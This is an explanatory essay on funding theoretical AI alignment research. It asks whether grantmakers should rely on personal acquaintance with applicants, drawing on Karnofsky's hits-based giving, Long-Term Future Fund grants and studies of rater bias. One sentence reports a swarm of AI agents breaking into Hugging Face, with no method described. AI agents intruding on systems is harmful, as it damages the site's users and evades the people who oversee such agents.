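# Personal trust as a reason to fund AI safety research that is hard to judge

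## What a funder must decide when research is hard to judge

A grantmaker (someone who investigates possible grants and recommends or decides which to make) has enough money to fund one more year of theoretical work on AI alignment, and two people have applied. Both want to work out what it would mean, mathematically, for an AI system to have a goal, so that someone could later check which goals a given system has. Both proposals are plausible, but the grantmaker has known one applicant for six years, has argued with her over earlier versions of the idea, and has watched her drop two approaches when they failed. The other applicant is a stranger. The grantmaker must decide whom to fund and whether that history should affect the choice.

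Some funders of AI safety research hold that when a proposal gives little evidence of how good the work will be, they must rely on what they know of the applicant's judgment and values. Critics reply that funders who rely on personal acquaintance mistake familiarity for competence and exclude people they have never met. Others would also back people rather than plans, but would choose them by public record or formal assessment.

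### Why a proposal can reveal so little

AI safety research aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes tests for dangerous abilities, methods of monitoring and restraining systems, and work on policy. Alignment is the part that deals with how the systems themselves behave. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes it in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) as the effort to steer advanced AI systems so that they reliably act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour.

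Some of this work produces results that outsiders can check. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyse the breach. One of them was Redwood Research, a nonprofit funded largely by philanthropy. Another investigator with the same logs could check such an analysis line by line.

Theoretical alignment work gives a funder less to check. Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents and goals are), describes many of its research problems as "deconfusion or finding definitions". A successful year may therefore produce a definition, and nobody may know whether it is good until other researchers try to build on it.

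The usual word for a field in this condition is "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who argued in 1962 that a mature science has a paradigm, a shared body of theory and method from which researchers learn which puzzles matter and what would solve them. As *Introduction: Kuhnian paradigms in AI* summarizes it, researchers in such a "normal science" run routine experiments within a theory that satisfies them, without worrying daily about whether it is adequate. Researchers in a pre-paradigm science are still struggling to reach that state.

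In arguments about funding, a pre-paradigmatic field is one whose researchers do not yet agree on its central problems, its methods or what counts as a good result. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* notes that people often apply the word to agent foundations, and to AI alignment more generally, because researchers there have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that these researchers do broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they want a paradigm for.

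For a grantmaker this matters more than ordinary uncertainty about whether a project will work. Reviewers of a malaria drug trial may differ over the drug's prospects, but they know what success would look like: more patients free of the parasite than in the comparison group. Two alignment theorists can read the same proposal, agree that the applicant will probably finish it, and still disagree about whether finishing it would matter. (How reliable expert reviewers are even in settled fields is a separate question.)

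### Projects, people and processes

The standard terms for the funder's options come from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025). *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky 2017) asks how a few donors can find many grants that they understand well enough to feel good about. It distinguishes three approaches and illustrates each with a grant for research into new malaria treatments. Karnofsky's "program officers" are grantmakers who work for the donor.

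In a project-based approach, the program officer hears of the malaria research and presents it to the donor or the board, explaining how it will work and why it is likely to succeed. The donor delegates the search for grants but still decides which projects to fund. Karnofsky criticized this approach because the donor makes the decision but knows less than the program officer, who knows less than the applicant. He had often seen program officers respond by recommending the grants they could most easily justify instead of the ones they thought best.

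In a people-based approach, the program officer becomes convinced that the malaria research is worth funding, and the donor defers to them without knowing the details. This leaves the judgment to whoever has the most expertise and context, so the approach depends on having picked the right person.

In a process-based approach, the donor invites proposals for malaria research, assembles a technical review board, asks each reviewer to rate each proposal on several criteria, and combines the ratings using a rule set in advance. Government funders such as the US National Institutes of Health often work like this. The method gives one person's whims or friendships less influence. Karnofsky complained that applicants learn to write for the criteria, that the process is slow and rigid, and that averaging many opinions screens out unusual bets.

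A program officer has the same three options when judging applicants. The officer can recommend a grant because the plan is convincing, because the people are, or because the application did well in a review. A grant can therefore depend on both the donor's trust in the grantmaker and the grantmaker's trust in the applicant. Karnofsky's malaria example of the people-based approach concerns the first kind of trust, and the case of the two alignment applicants concerns the second. A grantmaker who judged only the projects would find their plans equally good. Sending both plans to reviewers might break the tie, or might only show that the reviewers disagree about what the field needs.

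Karnofsky thought the people-based approach ideal for hits-based giving, which accepts that most grants may fail because a few very large successes can account for most of the good done. In practice his organisation mixed the approaches, and it was experimenting with a "50/40/10" rule for each program officer's portfolio. He and Cari Tuna, who then approved the grants, wanted to understand and feel excited about at least half of the portfolio. They wanted to see how another 40% might look very exciting to someone with more context. They would defer entirely to the program officer on the remaining 10%, even if they could see no case for a grant, provided the possible damage was manageable.

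Karnofsky and Tuna asked about projects largely to test the officer. If the half they understood looked good, they had some reason to trust the officer on the rest. Similarly, even when a grant was mainly a bet on the people running an organisation, they asked for an outline of planned projects, partly to see whether those people shared their goals. Once the plans looked sensible, they tended to make an unrestricted grant, which the recipient may spend as it judges best. A grantmaker who asks the two alignment applicants hard questions about their proposals may likewise be doing people-based funding, using the proposals to judge the applicants.

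Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that opened in 2026, combines a formal process with judgments about people. It uses the S-Process, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others developed for his Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi, 2026) explains that each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much they value each further dollar the applicant might receive. The evaluators then take turns giving to whichever remaining opportunity they value most. But donors begin by choosing whose evaluations to follow, which is a decision about people, and one of the four questions applicants must answer is who is involved.

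### Grounds for trusting a person

A funder that chooses to fund people rather than projects must still decide how to pick the people. Funding people is different from funding people you know, though listeners often take the first to imply the second. A funder can back a stranger because of ten years of published work, or fund an old friend's project strictly because the plan is good. A funder that decides to trust a person may do so on three quite different grounds.

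One ground for a funding decision is a track record, meaning past work that a stranger could inspect, such as papers, software or an organisation that the applicant built. Coefficient Giving uses this ground in *Project Tailwind* (2026), its call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, from September 2026, the programme offers up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more in exceptional cases where "teams have a strong track record". The National Institutes of Health also include investigators' training and track records among their criteria, so a process-based funder can consider the person as well as the plan. In a pre-paradigmatic field, a track record has some of the same problems as a proposal. Experts who disagree about what counts as a good result will disagree about how good the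 past results were, although everyone can look at the same work and argue about it.

Another ground is a structured assessment, in which people who have not met the applicants give them all the same task or interview and mark the answers against criteria fixed beforehand. The grantmaker might send the two alignment theorists the same flawed argument from the literature, give them a week to find and repair the flaw, and have the responses marked without names. The markers would be rating each person's ability, whereas the malaria review board rates proposals, and an applicant with no publications could do well.

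The remaining ground for a decision is personal acquaintance. The grantmaker has worked with the applicant, supervised her, or spent years disagreeing with her, or knows someone who has. Personal trust is confidence in a person's judgment or values that rests on such dealings. It can be second-hand, as when a grantmaker funds a stranger because a trusted colleague once shared an office with him.

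Donors also rely on personal ties when they choose grantmakers. Oliver Habryka, who launched Lightcone Commons, writes that many funders who find grantees hard to evaluate ask family members or trusted long-time friends to manage their giving. He does not think this goes well, because philanthropists and their foundations often end up with different goals.

Karnofsky's essay helps explain why the two slogans get treated as one. He reported that hiring had mostly convinced Open Philanthropy's staff that nobody can judge a person well without working alongside them for a long time. If that is right, a track record and a test will rarely be enough, and a funder that sets out to back people will end up mostly backing people it knows. That conclusion depends on the staff's view of what evidence is needed to judge someone, which could be wrong, or could be right for hiring staff but wrong for choosing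 grantees. Karnofsky also warned that deferring heavily to people leaves room for decisions based on "relationships rather than merit".

The dispute in AI safety funding is mainly about acquaintance. A funder can ask of every applicant how accurately their papers or a marked test would predict good research, but the funder is acquainted with only some applicants. The stranger in the opening example can send his papers today and take the test next week, but he can't add the six years of acquaintance to his application.

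### How much money is involved

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of AI safety research. Most of its money has come from Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose private foundation is Good Ventures. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026, it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

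Those totals cover every cause the organisation supports. Forbes India's *Change agents* notes that global health has received the largest share of the couple's giving so far, and puts the amount they have left to give at about $21 billion, excluding further sums in donor-advised funds. Single grants for AI safety can still be large, such as the $36 million Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research in November 2025.

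Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names two individual donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, as funders of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. Governments also fund the field. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, to 60 projects across eight countries. The fund was then about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

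The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a 26% stake in OpenAI, could come to rival Coefficient Giving. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued that stake at about $130 billion in March and reported that the foundation would invest at least $1 billion during 2026, compared with $7.6 million in 2024. Only part of this money is for AI safety, as it also funds health, jobs and community programmes, and the foundation's "AI resilience" work includes preparing for biological threats.

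Much more money may follow. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the owners spend a tenth of that each year, all causes together would receive nearly $40 billion annually, which Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026) rightly stressed in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this was a modelled projection and that nobody had committed the money.

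Anthropic went public in autumn 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give to AI safety. The money available could also shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn, like the newer donors, hold much of their wealth in assets that would lose value if the AI companies did.

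The people who judge applications are already short of time. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025. He worked well beyond the required hours in both years but still could not seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied heavily on heuristics.

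## The case for relying on people the funder knows

Karnofsky gave the fullest defence of relying on acquaintances in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving, and he developed parts of it in a 2017 essay on projects, people and processes. Both essays are about philanthropy in general, with AI safety as one cause among several. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. A few very large successes account for most of the good that philanthropy does.
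2. Before they succeed, the ideas behind them look weak to most people, including many experts.
3. The reasons for backing such an idea are hard to write down, because they draw on a great deal of background knowledge.
4. A funder who decides by the written case will therefore miss many of the best grants, and should leave decisions to the people with the most context.
5. Nobody has enough context in every field, so a funder must find people whose judgment it can trust and defer to them.
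6. The people whose judgment a funder has most reason to trust are largely people it already knows.

If all six hold, a funder that shuts out its friends, or discounts what they recommend, will lose some of its best opportunities.

Premises 1 to 5 together support trusting people over plans, but they apply equally to strangers whom the funder picked by reading their published work. Only premise 6 is about people the funder knows, and Karnofsky argued for it largely from his own experience.

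### Rare successes and expected value

Karnofsky compares two hypothetical grants of $1 million. The safe grant would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The long shot has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A grant's expected value is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. This is 1 × 500 = 500 deaths prevented for the safe grant and (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 for the long shot. A funder that cares only about expected value should be indifferent between them. If the long shot's chance of success were 11%, the funder should prefer it, even though it would fail 89% of the time.

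A large funder can spread the risk. Ten independent long shots, each with a 10% chance of success, would prevent 5,000 deaths on average, with about a 35% chance that all ten fail (0.9^10). With forty, the chance that all fail drops to about 1.5%.

The arithmetic shows only that a long shot can be as good as a safe grant. Karnofsky used historical examples to argue that long shots produce most of the good in practice. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, advised by Margaret Sanger, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession, with no way of predicting whether they would succeed. He also compared philanthropy with venture capital, where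 the profits from a few investments cover the losses on many others.

We cannot tell from famous successes how many similar bets failed. Karnofsky (2016) acknowledged this survivorship bias in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, but thought such successes were frequent and important enough to be worth imitating.

If he is right, good grantmaking depends heavily on estimating small probabilities well. Suppose a grantmaker would give the alignment theorist a 10% chance of success based on her proposal alone, but gives her 20% after six years of arguing with her. The higher estimate doubles the grant's expected value, whereas an estimate of 5% would have halved it.

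### Ideas that look weak on paper

Good opportunities look weak partly because other funders have already taken the ones that look strong. Governments must justify their spending to voters and companies must make a profit, so if an idea has solid evidence and expert agreement behind it, somebody has probably paid for it. A philanthropist looking for neglected work will therefore find mostly ideas with thin evidence and plenty of doubters. Karnofsky expected outsiders to think many of Open Philanthropy's decisions were poor, and accepted that the outsiders would sometimes be right.

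Most ideas that look weak are weak, so a funder that stops requiring strong evidence needs another way to find the exceptions. Karnofsky's answer was deep knowledge of the field. His example was Open Philanthropy's work on macroeconomic stabilization, meaning policy to limit recessions and inflation. The staff had formed their views over years of discussion with experts and could not easily summarize them. He thought this difficulty was related to why the area was neglected, since a cause that is easy to explain to outsiders probably has other supporters.

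He also worried that staff would avoid any grant that would be hard to defend in the public write-up. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff argue for a grant internally, and other staff prepared the public write-up after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

AI safety fitted this account unusually well in 2016. When Karnofsky first came across the idea of risks from advanced AI, in 2007, he wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed concerned, and guessed that they had strong reasons not to be. He later concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, because the risks combined technical and social questions that didn't belong to any particular branch of computer science. Much of the attention to the subject had come from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Karnofsky belonged to the movement and had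 come to see it as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group".

A funder who wanted an informed opinion on AI risk in 2016 therefore had to consult a small community, and this funder had many friends in it. That gave premise 6 real support at the time. The support is weaker now because the field is too large for any grantmaker to know everyone with an informed view. The UK's Alignment Project alone supports dozens of projects.

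### From trusted people to known people

Karnofsky preferred to have as few people as possible setting strategy because he thought that averaging opinions screens out unusual bets. Open Philanthropy hoped that Chloe Cockburn would in effect decide its work on criminal justice, and that Lewis Bollard would do the same for farm animal welfare.

Karnofsky described the ideal as finding people who would make the decisions he and Tuna would make with more expertise, context and time. A program officer could then look for people like that in a narrower area. For example, once Open Philanthropy had identified corporate campaigns for cage-free eggs as promising, it sought out people working on them. Karnofsky added that someone might represent the funder's values well in one area and poorly in another, so trust had to be specific to a subject.

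The 50/40/10 rule was a way of keeping that trust under review, but the half of a portfolio that Karnofsky and Tuna understood was not a random sample. An officer might be good at choosing grants that are easy to explain and bad at choosing the others, and the rule would be slow to reveal this.

This kind of trust is personal because it rests on the funder's own dealings with the officer, but the officer may have started as a stranger who answered a job advertisement. The funder gets to know the officer through the work, asking questions and relaxing its scrutiny as the answers hold up.

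Karnofsky's picture of the ideal grant has the same structure. A trusted staff member who knows a cause deeply is very excited about somebody whose unusual approach few others appreciate, and wants to support that person with few or no conditions. When Karnofsky asks what could go wrong, the staff member has already thought about it. The staff member needs to understand the researcher's work, but could have discovered it in a journal. On this account, how well donors know their grantmakers matters more than how well grantmakers know their grantees.

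There are two further reasons for a funder to know its grantees. Karnofsky had learned from hiring that it is hard to judge people without working with them. He also expected that choosing people for their general impressiveness would favour those who were already successful and influential, in fields that were already popular. A funder looking for neglected work would therefore need to know more about a person than that they are widely admired. Knowing them personally is one way to learn more, though carefully reading their less well-known papers might also be enough.

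### Karnofsky's argument against recusing friends

A conflict of interest is a personal, financial or professional tie that could sway a funding decision. Many institutions handle such ties by having the person step aside, or recuse themselves. Karnofsky considered but rejected a policy of asking his friends to recuse themselves from advising him or seeking support from Open Philanthropy.

His interest in effective giving had led him to become friends, and share a house, with people who had the same interest. He spent much of his time with those who most shared his values and his way of weighing evidence. Barring them, he argued, would mean losing advice from some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He expected a very few projects to account for much or most of Open Philanthropy's impact, so he thought that losing those people's ideas could dramatically lower the expected value of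 its work. The problem was even greater for program officers, because Open Philanthropy had deliberately hired specialists with strong connections in their fields. Some officers were friends with many of the people best placed to advise them or receive grants.

This argument depends less on impact being concentrated in a few projects than it seems to. Barring a random tenth of applicants would lose a tenth of the expected value, however unevenly the successes fell. Barring friends would lose more than a proportional share only if their ideas were better than average. Karnofsky believed they were, because he had chosen many of his friends for the quality of their thinking. A critic can therefore accept his claims about rare successes and still reject his conclusion by doubting that his friends' ideas were unusually good.

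His argument is also strongest against the rule he considered, which would exclude the friend. If the friend could apply but another grantmaker decided, the idea could still be funded. The drawback would be smaller, since the person who best understands the idea could still give evidence, but someone with less context would have to make the choice.

Karnofsky did not think that a funder should ignore these ties, and granted that they greatly raise the risk of a biased decision. He listed five safeguards:

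- Staff always disclose relevant connections to the people making the decision.
- They make a strong effort to find other viewpoints beforehand, including the best counterarguments they can identify.
- Key staff try, as far as is practical, to understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers.
- Staff always ask themselves how their relationships might be distorting their view.
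- They seek input from colleagues who have no conflict of interest or social tie in the case.

Nobody can easily check how honestly a grantmaker examined their feelings about a friend, though a manager can check whether the grantmaker disclosed the friendship or consulted an unconnected colleague. Karnofsky expected that, even with every safeguard in place, staff would sometimes want to recommend a grant that many of their friends strongly supported but that interested few people outside their circle. He thought refusing all such grants would mean missing some of Open Philanthropy's best opportunities.

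### Too few people to investigate strangers

Investigating a stranger also takes time, and AI safety has few people to do it. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had recently left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. The grantmaker spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The grantmaker also expected the field to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, which would be roughly $17 million to $33 million for each full-time position. If the average grant were $500,000, each person would have to recommend between 33 and 67 grants a year and also read the applications they turned down.

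The former grantmaker regularly saw plausible proposals wait too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. They were trying to persuade readers to become grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but Zvi had a similar experience at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Hiring grantmakers is slow partly because the job requires trust. A manager can review a new researcher's paper before it goes out, but will struggle to review a new grantmaker's judgment quickly, so organisations are cautious about handing over authority.

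Alfrink (2019), in *EA is vetting-constrained*, argued that effective altruism had billions of dollars and many talented people looking for work, but too few grantmakers to vet new organisations. Funders who could not check a newcomer in time would play it safe and either decline or back an established group. Alfrink presented this as a personal impression and supported it with anecdotes. One rejected start-up learned that the funder lacked the expertise to evaluate its project and so relied more on "the strength and quality of references". Another approached at least four funders, but three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its answer. Alfrink first published the post under a pseudonym, fearing that criticizing funders might harm projects that needed their money. Agarwalla (2020), in *Collection of constraints in EA*, later listed it under Alfrink's name.

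Grantmakers who replied to Alfrink only partly agreed. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy thought the claim roughly right but imprecise. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had already made some of the easy grants and that the remaining ones took more effort, for instance because the case was confusing or because "we don't know the people involved". Denise Melchin managed a different fund, for projects to build the effective altruism movement. All its earlier grantees had come through its managers' personal network, and when it first held an open round, it received fewer applications than expected and the managers had time to spare. Another commenter thought hiring more grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped, because grantmakers had to consult senior experts about ambitious projects and those experts' time was the scarcest resource.

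A grantmaker can evaluate people she knows more quickly because she has already done much of the investigation, usually without meaning to. Suppose she has forty hours, and needs five to reach a confident decision about an acquaintance and twenty for a stranger. She can investigate eight acquaintances or two strangers. If the two groups are equally promising, she'll find more good grants by looking at acquaintances.

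Unlike most of Karnofsky's arguments, this one directly supports favoring acquaintances, and it requires only that they be quicker to judge, not that they be better researchers. But it applies only to how a grantmaker spends her time. Once she has spent twenty hours on a stranger's work and been impressed, it gives her no reason to prefer her friend. The argument would also be weaker if funders hired more grantmakers or found a quicker way to assess people they had never met.

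### Personal knowledge in the 2019 Long-Term Future Fund grants

Few funders have explained their reliance on personal knowledge as openly as the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on the long-term future, including AI safety. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists grants totaling $875,150 to 21 recipients and gives the managers' reasons.

Alex Zhu, one of the managers, recommended $30,000 each for three people doing "deconfusion" research, in which a good year may produce only a definition. One of them, Anand Srinivasan, wanted a framework that would let researchers prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent, based on its architecture and training. For instance, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can represent positions and sequences of moves but not a malicious plan. According to the write-up, Srinivasan had founded a software company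 with Zhu and managed a team of six engineers there for two years.

Zhu gave two reasons for the grant. He thought the research directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety every time he talked with Srinivasan. He gave nearly the same reasons for the other researchers, Nikhil Kunapuli and David Girardo, although Girardo also had a recommendation from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Zhu was relying on what he had learned from years of conversation, which a short proposal could not have shown him. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of all three people's work after the grants were paid.

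Oliver Habryka, also a manager of the fund, was more hesitant about recommending $20,000 for Connor Flexman to do independent research. The two lived in the same group house, which Habryka disclosed as a conflict of interest. He added that he was the grant's main advocate on the committee and had seen no "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" of Flexman's judgment and competence. He recommended it anyway because he and others he had spoken to saw potential in Flexman, and because John Salvatier, a researcher whose work excited Habryka, strongly wanted Flexman as a collaborator. Disclosure, the defence's first safeguard, let readers see how much the recommendation relied on personal impressions, but gave them no independent way to test those impressions.

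Habryka's case for giving Tegan McCaslin $30,000 to research AI forecasting and strategy rested partly on the difficulty of finding someone new. He compared it with advice given to start-ups that it is easier to relocate someone who has already shown trustworthiness and skill. He wrote that an equally able outsider would need a few years to understand the community and show that people could trust them. He had looked briefly at McCaslin's research and liked it, but said that this was not why he recommended the grant. He would want to spend much more time reading her work and talking with her before renewing it.

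Habryka felt least confident about the grant to Orpheus Lummis, who received $10,000 to study AI safety before a doctorate. The fund had supported Lummis before, and the reviews were generally positive, but Habryka did not know Lummis well. He wrote that with slightly more time, he would probably have talked with Lummis in person.

Habryka's case for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who received $30,000, shows that a grantmaker can back a person without citing any friendship. Turner had studied mathematics in public on the web forum LessWrong, where he reviewed textbooks and asked for criticism of his ideas. Habryka admired this, but doubted that Turner's research topic, how to measure an AI system's impact on its surroundings, would solve the main problems of alignment. He recommended the grant as an endorsement of how Turner worked and explicitly not of the research direction. Even so, he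 said he would probably not have recommended it if other alignment researchers whose judgment he trusted had not been excited about the work. Anyone could have read Turner's posts, but these researchers' endorsements, which were of the work and not of Turner as a friend, depended on whom Habryka knew.

### How Coefficient Giving describes the approach now

*Hits-Based Giving* is Coefficient Giving's current statement of the approach. It has no publication date and says only that it draws on a 2016 article. It mentions SB 79, a California housing law signed in October 2025, and it was online by June 2026, so its current text dates from between those months.

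The page keeps much of the original argument, including the comparison between preventing 500 deaths for certain and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, and the examples of the Green Revolution and the pill. It still says that consensus filters out unusual ideas, and describes specialist staff who build "high-trust relationships" with the best-informed people in their fields. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the staff who know a cause best. Experienced staff can approve some grants themselves, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days.

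The page no longer includes the 2016 passage on conflicts of interest, intellectual bubbles and echo chambers, which contained five safeguards and the argument against recusing friends. It also omits the warning that staff should not expect to justify every grant fully in writing, and the principle of supporting strong leaders with few or no strings attached. The page gives no reason for these changes, and they do not show whether Coefficient Giving now treats applications from friends differently.

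Several of the additions favour evidence that a stranger could supply. Coefficient Giving now looks for people and teams with strong track records. It says one of its most consistent findings is that past performance predicts future results, though it gives no figures. It tries to fund only grantees with clear goals and "legible outputs", meaning results that others can see and understand. Staff forecast each grant's chance of success and compare the forecasts with what happens. The page also adds a caveat to the expected-value example. The organisation may prefer the safer of two grants, even when the riskier one looks better in theory, because it suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

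Compared with the six premises, the current page keeps the case for trusting people with deep knowledge but drops the defence of relying on friends. Under one new rule, the organisation does not fund a project if it is unsure what success would look like. This could be awkward for theoretical alignment work, where a good result may be hard to recognize even after it arrives.

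## The objection that familiarity is mistaken for competence

Suppose the grantmaker funds the alignment theorist she has known for six years and turns the stranger down. A critic could object that she has grown fond of the theorist through years of friendly argument and has mistaken her fondness for evidence of ability. The critic could add that someone who cannot judge the research cannot tell who is good at it, however well she knows them. A third theorist, better than either applicant, may never have applied because he knows nobody in the field, and the grantmaker would then never find out about him.

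These errors are separate, and correcting one may not correct the others. A colleague who has never met the applicant could offset the grantmaker's fondness for him. But if the colleague could not judge the research either, that error would remain, and he would not have heard of the missing theorist.

Karnofsky conceded part of this objection in 2017. He warned of decisions based on "relationships rather than merit" and wrote that he knew of no reliable and reasonably quick way to evaluate people. He also granted that fixed criteria and multiple reviewers avoid these problems. He thought they could work very well for a funder that mainly wants to avoid supporting poor work or seeming unfair, which was not his own funder's main aim.

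### Liking someone and knowing them

Familiarity bias means rating people more highly than their known ability justifies because one knows or likes them. It may not require friendship, since people tend to like things more simply because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the "mere-exposure effect". But a grantmaker can like someone without overrating their work, so the critic also needs evidence that liking changes how people describe each other.

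In the first study in Leising, Erbs and Fritz's *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality* (2010), which had a sample of 403, informants described people they knew. Those who liked the person more described them more favorably, as more extraverted, agreeable, open and conscientious, and less neurotic.

Perhaps people like those who really are more conscientious. Leising and colleagues designed the second study to separate the two explanations. Ninety informants each named someone they did not like, and that person then chose a second informant, so the researchers could compare two descriptions of the same person. The chosen informants liked the person very much and described them very positively. The study also found some evidence that informants who liked the person less were more accurate. Informants who felt they knew the person better did not agree with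 each other more, although they were more willing to write something negative.

The researchers recommend choosing referees independently of the candidate's wishes where possible. A grantmaker could ask an applicant to list everyone she has worked with, then pick two names from the list. The first study also found that informants described the people they liked as more similar to one another. If grantmakers do the same, one with ten friends among the applicants may overrate them all and struggle to tell which is best.

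The best reply is that people who know someone well also know more about them. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, combined results from 263 independent samples, covering 44,178 people whom others had rated. One of their three analyses compared each person's self-ratings with ratings by someone else. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. These are the results for three traits, after a correction for the way ratings vary when the same person repeats them:

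| Who gave the rating | Conscientiousness | Openness | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Friend | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Work colleague | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Stranger | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

People can be wrong about themselves, so agreement with a self-rating is an imperfect test of accuracy. But Connelly and Ones also checked ratings against behaviour and found that other people's ratings predicted academic achievement and job performance substantially better than self-ratings did.

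Both sets of findings can be true, because inflation that is the same for everyone does not affect a correlation. If every friend added one point on a ten-point scale, the order of the people they rated would not change, and neither would the correlation. This bias would not change a grantmaker's choice between two friends, but it could change her choice between a friend and a stranger. If the friend deserves a 6 and the stranger a 6.5, she would give the friend a 7, rate the stranger correctly, and fund the weaker candidate.

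The table also raises a problem for Karnofsky's view that the only good way to evaluate people is to work with them for a long time. Colleagues judged conscientiousness only slightly more accurately than strangers did. Connelly and Ones concluded that frequent contact improves accuracy a little, but that a large gain requires intimacy. The colleague figure for conscientiousness comes from only 11 samples, and colleagues may judge a person's work better than their personality. If the pattern does carry over to grantmaking, grantmakers learn the most about people by being friends or living with them, and conflict-of-interest rules are meant to catch those relationships.

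Connelly and Ones describe a 2003 study by Kurtz and Sherker of college roommates who had not previously met. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings of each other matched self-ratings only modestly on every trait except conscientiousness. By week 15, they matched about as well as ratings by friends or relatives usually do, and the quality of the relationship made no difference. This suggests that intimacy improved the ratings because the roommates saw each other up close, whether or not they liked each other.

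One person's view of an applicant has limited reliability, even if that person is well placed to observe them. If *r* is the correlation between two raters' views of the same person, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Connelly and Ones calculate that with a typical *r* of 0.30, it takes ten raters to bring this reliability above 0.80. Even for friends and relatives rating extraversion, the easiest trait to see, *r* is about 0.45, and it takes five raters. A funder who wants to use personal knowledge should therefore ask several people who know the applicant independently of one another, instead of relying on one grantmaker's impression.

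All these studies are about personality, and a conscientious, open-minded person may still have poor ideas about alignment. Studies of reviewers who know their applicants test the objection more directly.

### How a non-expert can choose an expert

A funder who cannot judge research might ask an adviser who can. But to choose a good adviser, the funder has to know who judges research well, which seems to require being able to judge it herself. A second adviser could vouch for the first, but then the funder would need a reason to trust the second. In practice the chain often ends with somebody the funder has known for years. The critic objects that the funder stops there because she feels sure of her friend, though she has no better grounds for trusting him than for trusting anyone else in the chain.

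In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether one person can examine another who claims some knowledge, such as medicine, and tell whether he has it. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a novice may have good reasons to believe one of two disagreeing experts over the other, even without understanding the subject. He listed five possible sources of evidence, and knowing an expert personally helps more with some than with others.

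A novice usually can't check the premises of two experts' arguments, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is a practised debater. The grantmaker has plenty of this evidence about the applicant she knows, including the two times the applicant gave up a failed approach. But most of it comes from arguments with the grantmaker herself, who may be an easy opponent. She might learn more by asking the two applicants to criticize each other's proposals in writing, which the stranger could do just as well as the applicant she knows.

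**Agreement from other experts.** If several people in the field admire an applicant, that seems like strong evidence. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, that it may add nothing. Let H be the claim that the applicant is a good researcher, and suppose that two grantmakers, Ann and Ben, both believe it. Learning Ann's opinion should multiply our odds on H by

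P(Ann believes H, if H is true) / P(Ann believes H, if H is false).

Learning Ben's opinion as well should multiply them again by

P(Ben believes H, if Ann does and H is true) / P(Ben believes H, if Ann does and H is false).

If Ben believes whatever Ann believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, so his agreement doesn't change the odds. The ratio is also 1 if he follows Ann only 40% of the time but is just as likely to follow her when she is wrong as when she is right.

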